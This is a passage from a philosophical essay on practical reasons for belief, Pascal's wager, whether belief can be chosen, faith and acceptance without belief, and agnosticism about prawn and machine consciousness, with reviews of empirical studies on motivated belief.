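The asymmetry makes sense when the practical consideration is how bad a mistake would be, because a neutral person makes no claim that could be false. It makes less sense for bribes. Worsnip imagines an eccentric millionaire who will pay you $1,000,000 if you can avoid believing that a game starts at 3 pm, despite your strong evidence that it does. The money seems irrelevant to when the game starts, just as the billionaire's prize is irrelevant to Caesar's hairs. Archer's view is therefore most plausible if it covers only practical considerations connected with the risk of error.

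### Someone undecided about God

Suppose a woman has a credence of about 0.5 in God's existence, and her family will break up unless she believes. Evidentialists will say that neutrality is the only attitude she has reason to hold. They can add that saving her family is a good reason to try to become a believer, for example by spending time with religious people, but that her evidence would not support the resulting belief.

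Rinard would tell her to believe if that would be best overall. By the same principle, a woman with the same evidence but an atheist family should disbelieve. A pluralist would ask the first woman to weigh her family against the risk of being wrong, and the answer would depend on how much she should care about each. Under the tie-breaker rule, she may believe for her family's sake, but if a new argument lowered her credence to 0.3, she would have to give up the belief even though her family needed it just as much.

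Under pragmatic encroachment, she could not count her family's unity in favour of belief, and she would need more evidence than usual if a mistake about God would have very bad consequences. Quanbeck and Worsnip's view helps her only if her evidence permits belief as well as neutrality, in which case her family's unity can decide between them.

Archer faced a similar choice when, as an evangelical minister in Trinidad and Tobago, he began to doubt that God exists. After his agnosticism became public, he lost his position, was excommunicated by his church, became estranged from many friends and family, and moved to the United States. He wondered at the time whether these consequences were reasons to go on believing. If they were, he writes, his sacrifice may have been needless. He thinks they were not, but acknowledges that his history gives him a motive to reach that conclusion.

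## Can people choose such beliefs, and do the promised benefits appear?

Even if losing his position and his friends had been a reason for Archer to go on believing in God, he might have been unable to do so. In 1988 the American philosopher William Alston asked whether you could start to believe, just by deciding to, that the United States is still a British colony, if someone offered you $500 million to believe it and you wanted the money much more than the truth. Alston was sure that he could not, and doubted that anyone could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), contemporary philosophers widely reject the idea that we can form a belief as directly as we call up an image of a pine tree.

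Alston tests whether people can choose their beliefs by asking them to believe something they know to be false, but unknowable claims are not known to be false. Sharon Ryan adds that a driver who could not bring herself to run over a mother and child, even for a million dollars, still drives past them freely. So being unable to do something outrageous doesn't prove that we lack control. The fourteenth-century English friar Robert Holcot considered the harder case, in which both sides of a question are open. He thought that a man in this position cannot command himself to assent to either side. Someone who tries to believe that Caesar had an even number of hairs will probably find the same.

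### Williams's argument

Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that this inability is not just a limit of human psychology. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If I could acquire a belief at will, I could acquire it whether or not it was true.
2. I would know that I had this power.
3. So I could recognize something as my own belief while regarding it as false.
4. But to believe a claim is to take it to be true, so this is impossible.

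The second step is weak. Barbara Winters pointed out that someone could have the power to believe at will without realizing it. Jonathan Bennett imagined a people, the Credamites, who can sometimes will themselves into a belief for which they have some inconclusive evidence, and who immediately forget how they acquired it. They experience no conflict, because each of them thinks they acquired the belief in the usual way. Buckareff, who has tried to repair the argument, acknowledges that philosophers widely regard the original as a failure.

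Winters kept a more modest claim, that nobody can believe something while also believing that this belief arose and persists in a way unconnected with its truth. If she is right, the billionaire's pill must make you believe that the number of Caesar's hairs was even, and must also either make you forget that you took it or supply some apparent evidence. Otherwise you would realize that the belief came from a pill and be unable to keep it.

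Pamela Hieronymi argues that to believe a claim is to settle whether it is true. The benefits of believing bear only on whether the belief would be good to have, so a person cannot settle whether the claim is true by thinking about them. Kieran Setiya objected that the same reasoning would prevent anyone from voluntarily intending to form a belief, and Hieronymi accepts this consequence. Her argument excludes believing directly for acknowledged benefits, but leaves open whether people can choose between attitudes that their evidence allows.

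### When the evidence leaves room

Carl Ginet describes a driver who, fifty miles into a trip, wonders whether she locked the front door. Her memory is good but not conclusive, and she decides to believe that she did. Blake Roeber imagines someone walking towards a blurred road sign. At first she should have no belief about what it says, but from two feet away she should believe that it says "Exit 15". Roeber argues that at some point in between, her evidence supports believing and suspending judgment equally, and she can choose either.

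Elizabeth Jackson argues that most people are in this position about religion, so Pascal's argument can apply to belief itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the person need only think her evidence allows both attitudes, whether or not it does. But Roeber's walker chooses between believing and suspending judgment, and she has some evidence for the belief. Someone who thinks that nothing favours either side has no such choice. Even people whose evidence does allow both attitudes may not be choosing a belief. Alston would say that the driver has only decided to proceed as if the door were locked.

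Richard Feldman describes an undisputed way to control some beliefs. If you want to believe that the lights in your office are off, you can go there and turn them off. This method does not work for the claims discussed here, because we have no similar way to make them true.

### Pascal's indirect route

Pascal advised someone who accepted the wager but could not believe to do as earlier converts had, by taking holy water and having masses said. Alston compares such efforts to believe to learning an instrument or training for a marathon, but thinks they are much less reliable. He calls them an influence over belief, since a person may attend mass for years and never come to believe.

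John Locke used the same distinction in his defence of religious toleration. A magistrate can force people to attend church but cannot force them to believe, so laws against unbelief demand something people cannot do at will. Locke still thought we affect our beliefs by choosing what to examine and how carefully.

The indirect route sometimes works because it can give people what looks like evidence for the belief. A newcomer to a congregation hears testimony from people she comes to trust, spends less time on objections, and may have experiences during prayer that seem to her to be of God. She then does not have to regard her belief as unconnected with the truth, so Winters's principle does not rule out her belief.

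This also limits which beliefs a person can acquire by Pascal's method. No congregation believes that Caesar had an even number of hairs, and no experience could seem to reveal it, so a person who wanted that belief could not acquire it this way. The method can work for belief in God because many people think that there is evidence for God. Pascal's premise that reason can decide nothing is therefore hard to reconcile with his advice, since a convert who still accepted the premise would have to explain why attending Mass had brought her any closer to the truth.

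Clifford would object that the convert is stifling her doubts, as the shipowner did. The objection is fair if she avoids unbelievers and their books in order to become convinced. It is less fair if she joins a congregation to learn what its members know and keeps listening to their critics, but then she cannot be confident that she will end up with the belief she wanted.

### Do people believe for the benefits?

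A convert's wish for heaven explains why she went to mass, but Shah and Kelly would say it is not her reason for believing in God. In *Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019), Rinard criticizes earlier pragmatists for assuming that people can believe without evidence, which evidentialists deny. She grants that people may need evidence to form a belief, but argues that their reason for believing can still be practical.

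In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a parent comes home to a suspicious smell, and her teenage son says he has been burning incense. She has moderate evidence that he has been smoking cannabis, and she knows that believing it would badly damage their relationship. If she believes her son, then on Rinard's approach his word could make the belief possible while the relationship is her reason for holding it.

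The philosopher Vahid replies in *No practical reasons for belief* (2022) that in such cases the practical consideration causes the belief in the wrong way. He compares them to the "deviant causal chains" that pose a problem for theories of action. In Donald Davidson's well-known case, a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The thought of letting go so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. The climber's wish caused the man to fall, but he did not drop him for that reason or any other. Similarly, the parent's fear of losing her son may make his story seem more convincing, and she then bases her belief on his story. Vahid observes that pragmatists' examples usually involve strong emotions, such as dread of damnation or love for a friend.

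A pragmatist might answer that the parent would stop believing her son if the relationship no longer mattered to her, so the relationship must be her reason for believing him. Vahid argues that this test fails. In his example, an expert on birds says he has just seen white ravens on campus. A colleague doubts this, runs out to check, slips, and sees white ravens in the tree above him. He would give up his belief if the expert admitted to a mistake, but he holds it because of what he saw. So being ready to drop a belief when a consideration disappears does not show that the belief is based on it.

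Vahid's comparison means that pragmatists need an account of how a benefit can lead to a belief in the right way. It does not rule out believing for a practical reason, since the parent might be unlike Davidson's climber. The missing account is a problem for the view that benefits justify the belief itself. Pascal does not need it, because his argument requires only the weaker claim that someone who sees the benefits can take steps that may end in belief.

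### What people think they ought to believe

Researchers have asked people without philosophical training whether beliefs are chosen. John Turri, David Rose and Wesley Buckwalter found that most of their participants agreed that characters in short stories had chosen what to believe. Nikolaj Nottelmann and colleagues replied that people also call a belief "chosen" when it was acquired by obviously indirect means, so the answers do not show that anyone can believe at will. Corey Cusimano and Geoffrey Goodwin found that people attribute more control over beliefs to others than to themselves.

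*Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2020) examines the separate question of whether people approve of believing beyond the evidence. The study recruited 839 American adults online and gave each of them one of six stories. In one, a man's childhood friend denies owning cocaine that police found in the friend's room, although much of the evidence is against him. In another, a woman's husband has a cancer that only 15 per cent of patients survive for more than a year. Participants first estimated the probability that a perfectly detached artificial intelligence would assign on the character's evidence, and then said what the character ought to believe.

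On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant a more favourable belief, the accurate estimate averaged 31 and the belief the character ought to hold averaged 41, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Of the participants, 53 per cent gave a higher number for what the character ought to believe than for the accurate estimate.

| Story | Most accurate | Ought to believe |
|---|---|---|
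| Friend accused of owning cocaine | 39 | 44 |
| Husband with cancer | 24 | 36 |
| Newlywed told that 70 per cent of similar couples divorce | 49 | 68 |
| Woman at a practice where 90 per cent of surgeons are men | 30 | 31 |

Whether the friend is guilty is already settled, so believing in his innocence cannot help to make it true. The experiment also distinguished between morality affecting which beliefs fit the evidence and morality giving people reason to believe beyond it. Participants marked the most hopeful belief still consistent with the evidence, on average 54 for the character and 50 for the machine, so they allowed the character a slightly more generous reading of the same facts. But 17 per cent of all participants said that the character ought to believe something beyond the limit they had set for that character.

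In a second experiment, 1,021 people judged beliefs that two characters already held. Both characters had the same evidence, but one had a moral reason for optimism, such as loyalty to a friend, and the other merely preferred to be optimistic. When both believed the hopeful claim, participants rated the belief of the character with the moral reason as more justified and permissible (5.02 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). The effect was small to moderate, and the difference in reasons accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation. In general, though, participants rated beliefs that followed the evidence more highly than optimistic ones (5.17 against 4.68).

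Some participants may have suspected that a close friend or husband knew something he had not shared. A third experiment therefore used only the newlywed's story and excluded everyone who thought the husband's evidence differed noticeably from his friend's, leaving 142 of 233 people. These participants estimated that the husband's evidence made divorce a little under 60 per cent likely. Yet they thought him more justified in believing there was no chance of divorce (5.24) than in believing there was a 70 per cent chance (4.05).

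These results are a problem for Shah's claim that someone who offers his own happiness as a reason for belief has not mastered the concept of belief. If the claim also holds for moral reasons, about half of the participants in the first experiment have not mastered the concept. An evidentialist can answer that "what ought she to believe?" is ambiguous, and that participants may have been saying which belief would be good for her to have. The second experiment makes this reply harder to defend, because loyalty also raised the ratings of whether the character had sufficient evidence, from 3.37 to 3.87. This increase fits pragmatic encroachment better, although that view does not usually let a moral benefit lower the standard of evidence.

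Cusimano warned in an interview with PsyPost that the experiments show only what people think it would be right to believe, not that they reason this way. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) then examined people's own beliefs. In this study, 122 people answered questions about nine claims, and another 225 answered questions about five claims each from a list of fifteen. The claims included "God exists" and "people have free will". Participants reported how confident they were, which way their evidence pointed, whether they believed the claim, and whether believing it would make them better or more helpful people.

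When people thought that their evidence did not favour a claim, they believed it in only 17 per cent of cases. The figure was 43 per cent for the fifth of beliefs they considered most morally valuable, and they generally felt justified. Moral value predicted belief even when perceived evidence was held constant, but convenience and popularity did not once moral value was taken into account. People attributed 59 per cent of the explanation for their beliefs to evidence and 16 per cent to moral benefits.

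So people do report beliefs of the kind that Winters's principle seems to exclude. But "did not favour" includes evidence that people thought was evenly balanced, and the data are correlations, which may arise because people come to value what they already believe. The comparison between moral and other benefits still suggests that James's and Kant's appeals to moral stakes are closer to how people think than the example of a billionaire who offers a prize for believing something.

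### Mystery in religion and science

People also seem to expect less explanation in religion than in science. *Science demands explanation, religion tolerates mystery* (Liquin, Metz and Lombrozo, 2020) compared questions such as "Why is the center of the Earth so hot?" with questions such as "Why did God create the world?" In the first study, both believers and unbelievers thought that the scientific questions needed an explanation more, and that "It's a mystery" was a worse answer to them.

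The difference remained when the second study controlled for confidence statistically and when the third compared religious and scientific claims that the same person held with equal confidence. This counts against the explanation that people are less sure that God exists than that the Earth's centre is hot, and do not demand explanations of doubtful facts. The difference was larger where people thought that a religious explanation was beyond human comprehension, that it might not be the same for everyone, or that nobody should pursue it.

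This helps explain how an agnostic theist can be comfortable with her position, since people who accept that they cannot understand God's reasons may also find it natural that they cannot prove God exists. But the participants accepted not knowing why God does something, which is different from not knowing whether God exists. Their acceptance also doesn't support the belief, and someone who stops asking for explanations loses one way of discovering that she is wrong.

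### Does belief in free will improve conduct?

Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported in 2008 that students who had read a passage denying free will cheated more on an arithmetic test than other students. If disbelief makes people dishonest, they have a practical reason to keep believing in free will even if nobody can establish that it exists. Later experiments gave mixed results.

Oliver Genschow and colleagues combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (2023). Passages and other materials that argued against free will lowered people's belief in it by an average of 0.29 standard deviations and raised their belief in determinism by 0.17. But after correcting for small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the researchers found little evidence that the change affected behaviour or attitudes.

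Because the experimenters assigned the materials at random, differences between honest and dishonest people cannot explain the results. But a passage that takes a few minutes to read barely weakens a lifelong conviction, and experiments like these cannot show what would happen if a whole society gave it up for good. The argument from good conduct therefore has no reliable experimental support, though nobody has shown that the belief is useless. This somewhat supports Pereboom's view that we can do without the belief. It does not affect Kant's argument, which rests on what duty presupposes rather than on how believers behave.

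### Are people happier when they are certain?

Many surveys find that religious people report greater well-being than others. Luke Galen and James Kloet argued in *Mental well-being in the religious and the non-religious* (2011) that such comparisons are misleading when they group confident atheists with people who are unsure. Their participants included church members and members of a secular organization. People who were certain that God exists and people who were certain that he does not both had greater well-being than those in between.

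This would be awkward for agnostics, but it does not favour belief over disbelief, so it does not help Pascal's argument. It also does not show that certainty makes people happy, because a survey taken at a single time cannot show whether doubt makes people unhappy or unhappy people start to doubt. Confident believers and confident atheists may also be more likely to belong to a group of like-minded people, which might explain why they are happier. Archer would probably have counted as an unhappy agnostic in a survey taken just after his excommunication, but the loss of his church and friends might have explained much of his unhappiness.

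In *Religion, Social Networks, and Life Satisfaction* (2010), Chaeyoon Lim and Robert Putnam tried to separate the effects of religious belief and friendship, using interviews with the same Americans in 2006 and 2007. They concluded that people who regularly attend services are more satisfied with their lives because they make friends in their congregations. They found little evidence that private or subjective aspects of religion affected life satisfaction independently of attendance and friendship. But the friendships mainly benefited people with a strong religious identity, so an agnostic who joined only for the company might not gain as much.

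Pascal's promise that the convert will "gain in this life" is therefore partly right. Someone who follows his advice and makes friends at church may well be happier, but the friends seem to contribute more to her happiness than the doctrine does, and she can make them before she believes. No survey could test the reward in heaven, so for that Pascal depends on his argument about infinite value, which has difficulties with rival gods.

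### Does optimism help cancer patients live longer?

Philosophers often illustrate a practical reason for belief with an invented patient, such as Lee's John, who is more likely to survive if he believes he will. The actual evidence is much less encouraging.

In a French study of 101 people with head and neck cancer, Paul Allison and colleagues (2003) found that optimists were more likely to be alive a year after diagnosis. Larger studies have not confirmed this. Penelope Schofield and colleagues (2004) measured optimism in 179 Australian patients with lung cancer before treatment and found no evidence that it prolonged survival. James Coyne and colleagues (2007) followed 1,093 patients in clinical trials for head and neck cancer, 646 of whom died during the study, and found that emotional well-being did not predict how long they lived. That study measured mood rather than optimism, but it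 had far more deaths to analyse than the others.

The severity of illness also confounds any link between optimism and survival. Patients with more advanced disease feel worse and hear worse news from their doctors, so their pessimism may reflect a poor prognosis rather than cause it. Researchers can't randomly assign patients to be optimistic, so the closest test is to randomly assign them to psychological support. Pamela Goodwin and colleagues (2001) did this with 235 women whose breast cancer had spread. Those assigned to a weekly support group reported less distress but lived about as long as the others, with a median survival of 17.9 months against 17.6.

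The climbing example therefore still supports James's argument that some beliefs help make themselves true, but the medical example does not. Confidence can steady a climber's legs, and Cusimano and Lombrozo cite research linking it to better results in sport and school, where success depends on effort. A tumour's growth does not depend on effort in the same way. A patient may still have reason to be hopeful, because hope can make her remaining months better even if she does not believe she will recover.

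## Can one act on a claim without believing it?

People often act on claims they do not believe. A patient who doubts that she will recover can still go to every appointment and book a holiday for next year. Philosophers have described several ways to act on a claim without believing it. If one of these ways gave an agnostic what she wanted from belief, she would not need to break Clifford's rule to get it.

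### Using a claim as a premise

A defence lawyer may think that her client is probably guilty and still reason from his innocence at work. If he is innocent, somebody else had a key to the house, so she looks for that person and questions the witnesses accordingly. The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen would say that she accepts a claim she does not believe. In his sense, to accept a claim is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in some context, whether or not one feels that it is true. To believe it is to be disposed to feel that it is true. The lawyer stops using the premise outside her work, for example when she considers whether to hire her client as a babysitter.

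In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. Suppose a builder tells a homeowner that a new roof will cost between $20,000 and $30,000. When she works out whether she can afford it, she cautiously takes it for granted that it will cost $30,000. If a friend offers a prize for the closest guess, she says $25,000. Her beliefs about the cost are the same in both cases, but she reasons from a different premise. Bratman distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and from pretence. The homeowner is neither merely supposing nor pretending, because she will use her premise to decide whether to sign a contract.

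People can accept a claim at will, although it seems they cannot believe one at will. An evidentialist can therefore keep a strict rule for belief and a looser one for acceptance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. But some rewards require belief. The billionaire who pays people to believe that Caesar had an even number of hairs owes nothing to someone who merely reasons from that premise.

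A scientist who accepts a theory in van Fraassen's sense works within it but believes only what it implies about observable things. This requires more belief than Cohen's kind of acceptance does. A physicist who works on string theory but is undecided about its untested predictions accepts the theory in Cohen's sense but not in van Fraassen's.

### Faith without belief

*Propositional Faith* (Howard-Snyder 2013) argues that someone can have faith that a claim is true without believing it, although many people think that faith includes belief. Howard-Snyder thinks a football fan whose team is losing 21–3 can sensibly say that he has faith they will win but does not believe they will. He points out that "I can't tell whether what I've got to go on favours the existence of God, but I have faith that God exists" does not sound odd, although being in doubt about a claim is at odds with believing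 it. Someone who believes a claim will also tend to be surprised if it turns out false, whereas someone with faith may only be disappointed.

On Howard-Snyder's account, a person has faith that a claim is true if she thinks it would be good for it to be true, cares that it is, and takes some positive stance on its truth. Her faith must also be able to survive some bad news. Faith is incompatible with disbelief but doesn't require belief, since another positive stance, such as acceptance, can take its place. Howard-Snyder explains acceptance with an example from Alston. A general has too little information to believe any of several views about how best to deploy his troops, so he adopts the most promising one and gives orders based on it.

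Assuming is a still weaker stance. Howard-Snyder describes a hiker who was bitten by a rattlesnake on a trail in California, 24 miles from the nearest highway in either direction and with no phone signal. The hiker judged that going forward was slightly better than going back, and staggered on. He acted on the assumption that help lay ahead, but he would not have asserted that it did, and he would not have been surprised to find nobody. In another example, a man considers Christianity more likely than each of its serious rivals, but not more likely than all of them together. He confesses his sins and takes communion on the assumption that the Christian story is true.

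Most of this evidence concerns how English speakers use the word "faith". It shows that they can apply the word to someone in doubt, but not that such a person meets all of a particular religion's requirements. A god who rewards only believers, as in Pascal's table, might not reward the hiker's kind of faith.

### Buchak's account of faith

In *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence* (2017), the American philosopher Lara Buchak ties faith to action. On her account, a person performs an act of faith if they take a risk on a claim, choose to do so before examining further evidence, and would follow through even if some evidence against the claim came in. Taking a risk on a claim means choosing an act that is better than some alternative if the claim is true and worse if it is false. The person must also care about the claim, view its truth favourably and lack conclusive evidence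 for it.

To work out when such an act is rational, Buchak changes the usual calculation of expected value. List the possible outcomes from worst to best, with values u₁, u₂, …, uₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Start with the worst value and add each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

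If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the chance of doing better counts for less, so the person is averse to risk. Suppose she has a 0.6 chance of winning 10 and otherwise gets 0. The expected value is 6, but r(0.6) is 0.36, so she values the gamble at 0 + 0.36 × 10 = 3.6 and prefers a sure 5.

Buchak's main example is Mary, who must choose a business partner. Her colleague Andy is under investigation for fraud. A partnership with him is worth 9 if he is innocent and −1 if he is guilty, while a partnership with Bob is worth 7 either way. Mary has known Andy for a long time, and her credence in his innocence is 0.9. She thinks there is a 0.12 chance that the investigators' report will find him guilty, which would lower her credence to 0.83. If r(p) = p², choosing Andy now is worth

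−1 + 0.9² × 10 = 7.1

and so is slightly better than choosing Bob. After a guilty verdict Andy would be worth only about 5.9, and she would choose Bob. If she waits for the report, she has a 0.08 chance of ending up with −1, because the report may wrongly clear him, a 0.12 chance of 7 and a 0.8 chance of 9. Waiting is worth

−1 + 0.92² × 8 + 0.8² × 2 = 7.05

So Mary does best to commit herself without reading the report, even if it is free. Reading it might wrongly lead her to turn down a good partnership, and because she is averse to risk, this possibility outweighs the protection the report offers.

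The margin is small, and it depends on letting people weight risks in this way, which Buchak acknowledges is controversial. Someone who maximizes expected value would choose Andy whatever the report concluded, so reading it would make no difference to her. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence can never make such a person's decision worse by her own estimate. Buchak therefore concludes in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* that on the standard theory faith is rational only where gathering evidence or postponing the decision has a drawback.

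If the report finds Andy guilty and Mary hears about it anyway, her new credence favours Bob while her commitment favours Andy. On Buchak's account, Mary can lower her credence as the evidence requires and still keep to her decision, much as a married person may go through a period of doubt without leaving. Buchak thinks long projects are hard to complete without this kind of persistence, since almost any of them will look like a mistake at some point. She regards both sticking to the commitment and giving it up as rationally permissible.

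Clifford's shipowner also took a risk without looking for more evidence, but on Buchak's view this does not make his decision rational. An inspection would probably have settled whether the ship was safe, and she holds that it is better to wait for more evidence when evidence against a claim would be nearly conclusive.

### Faith when there is nothing left to find

Mary has a report she can refuse to read, but when no further evidence about a claim could exist, a person has nothing to refuse, and it is unclear whether acting on the claim can be an act of faith. Buchak, in *Rational Faith and Justified Belief*, considers three answers to which evidence a person must be willing to forgo to have faith. If she must forgo all possible evidence, faith will almost always be irrational, except where no possible evidence against the claim would be conclusive enough to be worth gathering. If she must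 forgo only the evidence currently available, a husband could count as having faith in his wife merely because there were no private detectives for hire. Buchak also suggests that the person must forgo the types of evidence normally available in our world, but she does not commit herself to any of the three answers.

The second answer makes faith in unknowable claims too easy, because anyone who took a risk on one would meet the condition. The third answer is better if we ask what the person would do, not just what she does. A widow may have faith that her late husband was loyal, although every letter and witness is gone. If she would have left the letters unopened had they survived, she has the attitude Buchak describes.

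Howard-Snyder and McKaughan (2020), in *Theorizing about faith with Lara Buchak*, reject the condition that faith requires a willingness to act without looking for further evidence. Someone who finds an envelope that will show whether her husband has been unfaithful might open it because she trusts him and expects it to clear him. In their view, faith requires resilience, and evidence is only one of the things that can test it. A believer may also have to persist through years in which prayer feels empty. This account suits unknowable claims better, since people can grow tired of acting on a claim even if no new evidence about it ever arrives.

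The harder problem is whether such faith is rational. Buchak's reason for committing early was the danger of misleading evidence, and there is no such danger if no evidence can come. Whether faith is rational then depends only on whether the risk is worth taking given the person's present credence. The finite version of Pascal's wager, with a credence of 0.05 in God, a reward of 1,000 if God exists and a loss of 10 if not, had an expected value of 40.5. For someone whose risk function r(p) is p², the wager is worth −10 + 0.0025 × 1,010, or about −7.5, so she should refuse. She should accept only if her credence is above about 0.1.

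McKaughan argues that faith centred on action can be rational on weak evidence for people who have certain values and are willing to take the risk. The formula allows for this, since a large enough reward or an r that reflects more tolerance of risk would reverse the verdict. But a person who has no credence at all in a claim cannot use the formula. It is also of no use for the claim about Caesar's hairs, because nothing anyone cares about depends on whether the number was even.

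### Hope and religious fiction

Hope requires much less than faith. On the usual account, hoping for something means wanting it and thinking it possible. Howard-Snyder gives the example of a climber lost on a mountain who waves at the sky because he hopes a rescue pilot will see him. The climber can do this while thinking that the pilot almost certainly won't. An agnostic can likewise pray in the hope that somebody is listening, and even a strict evidentialist has no reason to object. But hope does not entitle her to use the claim that God exists as a premise. If she gives away her savings on the premise that God will provide, she is relying on more than the possibility that he exists.

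The British philosopher Robin Le Poidevin has defended religious fictionalism, the view that people can take part in religion as they take part in a story. Readers grieve for Anna Karenina without believing that she existed, and a story can change how they treat others. In the same way, someone could let Christian worship move her and guide her conduct while treating its claims about God as true only in the story. A convinced atheist could practise religion this way, though she could not have faith on Howard-Snyder's account.

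The fictionalist must do without any benefit that depends on the story being true. A dying woman who treats heaven as fiction may find the story beautiful, but it gives her no reason to expect to see her husband again. Her only grounds for choosing one religion over another are their effects on her, and the case of friendships at church suggests that these effects may not depend much on doctrine.

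### Is it belief under another name?

Williamson holds that to believe a claim is, roughly, to be disposed to rely on it as if one knew it. On this view, a nun who has relied on God's existence in every decision for forty years believes that God exists, whatever she calls her attitude.

The objection fails against the lawyer and the homeowner, because each drops the premise outside the context where it is useful. It is more serious for religion, which is supposed to guide a person's whole life and so may leave no context in which she drops the premise. To reply, a religious person who accepts without believing has to rely on the other marks of belief. Alston lists several, including a readiness to answer "yes" when asked, a tendency to feel that the claim is true when it comes to mind, and surprise on learning that it is false. Acceptance, as he describes it, differs from belief only in lacking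 the feeling and being more hesitant, which is a small difference. Assuming a claim also lacks the ready "yes" and the surprise. So we could find out whether the nun only assumes that God exists by asking her, or by seeing whether she would be surprised to learn that he does not.

These tests may give different results at different times. Pascal expected people who lived as believers to come to believe, and a person who starts by assuming a claim may stop noticing that it is an assumption. Hope and fiction are easier to keep apart from belief, since neither requires a person to rely on the claim being true.

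### Is it insincere?

A lawyer who argues for a client she thinks guilty deceives nobody, because everyone in court knows what her job is. A congregation doesn't similarly understand that a member may be reciting a creed she doesn't believe. An agnostic theist can truthfully say "I believe", but a person who only accepts or assumes the creed says something false when she recites those words, unless she means them as a promise to live by it.

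Howard-Snyder answers that assuming is not pretending. People can pretend something they disbelieve, as when someone acts like a frog in charades, but they cannot assume it in his sense. Malcolm and Scott (2016), in *Faith, Belief and Fictionalism*, defend the traditional view that religious faith requires belief. They argue that without this requirement we cannot tell genuine faith from pretence or from a fictionalist's immersion in a story. One possible way to tell them apart is by what the person stands to lose if the claim is false. The hiker was staking his life on finding help ahead, whereas a fictionalist already expects that there may be nothing behind the story.

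The charge of insincerity is strongest against a fictionalist who lets others think she believes. She can avoid it by telling them she doesn't, though she may then lose some of the fellowship she came for. Someone who hopes that God exists can pray sincerely by beginning with "if you are there".

### Beings that may have experiences

An agnostic can put off religious practice indefinitely, though she might miss whatever it would have brought her. A cook who is about to boil live prawns cannot wait, because whatever she does will hurt them if they can feel pain. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that we have to make practical and legal decisions of this kind, and that we can make them without certainty. He holds that if the evidence makes it a realistic possibility that an animal can suffer, we should take precautions in proportion to the risk.

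He leaves it to public deliberation to decide what is proportionate, but an invented calculation shows why likelihood matters. Suppose that boiling a batch of prawns alive does 100 units of harm if they suffer and none if they do not, and that stunning them first imposes a burden of 5 units. At a credence of 0.2 that they suffer, the expected harm of boiling them alive is 20, so stunning is worthwhile. An agent whose r(p) is p² values boiling them alive at −100 + 0.8² × 100 = −36, so she would accept a burden of up to 36, rather than 20, to prevent it. The aversion to risk that made her refuse Pascal's wager makes her more careful with prawns. Both agents have reason to stun the prawns without believing that prawns feel pain.

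The method needs some idea of how likely suffering is. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that for conscious machines we have none. He starts from a narrow form of evidentialism, on which only scientific evidence should decide whether we attribute consciousness to an AI system. He then imagines a future machine that works on the same principles as current AI and has every feature that scientists would treat as a strong sign of consciousness in an animal. His argument has two premises:

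1. We have no deep explanation of consciousness, meaning one that tells us why a process comes with experience instead of happening without any.
2. Without a deep explanation, we cannot justify a verdict on whether the machine is conscious.

So we cannot justify a verdict. McClelland illustrates the premises with the global workspace theory, on which a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems at once. The theory can explain why people watching a basketball game closely may fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit, since information about the gorilla never reaches the workspace. It does not explain why broadcasting should feel like anything. Perhaps broadcasting is enough for consciousness wherever it happens, or perhaps only in a living body. All our evidence comes from living things, so it fits both possibilities equally well, just as our observations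 fit both a law that holds everywhere and one that holds only where we can observe.

McClelland thinks the evidence supports no level of confidence about whether the machine is conscious, though he allows that a revolution in the science of consciousness might change this. He distinguishes this agnosticism from caution, since he is not saying that the chances are even, or that the machine is probably conscious but we should not be sure.

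The same reasoning seems to make us agnostic about chimpanzees, since we have no deep explanation of their consciousness either. McClelland replies that we can cautiously extend what we know about human beings to other organisms, and that the obstacle arises only with things that are not alive. In a University of Cambridge article, he says that it is hard to find out whether prawns are conscious, but far harder to find out whether an AI system is. He adds that people kill about half a trillion prawns a year while evidence grows that they could suffer. He thinks it would be a serious mistake to worry about what is in effect a toaster while we harm conscious animals on that scale.

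He needs a reason to draw the line exactly there. The neuroscientist Megan Peters treats the difference as one of degree, so that the less a being resembles us, the less likely it is to be conscious. A prawn's nervous system is very different from a human's, and most of the evidence for theories of consciousness comes from people. If we may extend that evidence to prawns, a defender of machine consciousness can ask why we may not extend it a little further, to machines, with less confidence.

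Some philosophers think we can already tell whether machines could be conscious. David Chalmers argues that they could. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. Her behaviour never changes, so she still says that she sees colours and feels pain. It seems incredible that her experience would disappear along the way without her noticing, so Chalmers concludes that the right organization is enough for consciousness. McClelland thinks this begs the question. If consciousness did depend on living tissue, she would lose it at some point and still report having it, because the chips would produce the same words.

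Peter Godfrey-Smith, by contrast, cautiously denies that such a machine would be conscious. He thinks experience belongs to living subjects. In his view, once an organism's nervous system has large-scale patterns of activity that its senses modify and that guide its actions from a point of view, there is little left to explain about why this feels like something. McClelland replies that this account, like global workspace theory, does not explain experience. Even if it describes how animals become conscious, it does not rule out other ways of becoming conscious.

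Each side could also appeal to simplicity, but simplicity supports machine consciousness less strongly than it supports the vanished galaxy. Chalmers might say that a rule with an exception for silicon is like a law of physics with an exception for places we cannot observe. But nothing about the edge of our observations suggests that matter behaves differently there, while cells and chips differ in many ways that might affect consciousness.

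If McClelland is right, Birch's method gives no guidance about such a machine. With a range of credences from 0 to 1, the expected harm in the prawn calculation would range from 0 to 100, and we could not tell whether a precaution that cost 5 or 50 was proportionate. Birch proposes further research where we have almost no evidence about a being, as he thinks is true of nematode worms, but McClelland sees little hope that research will soon settle the question for machines.

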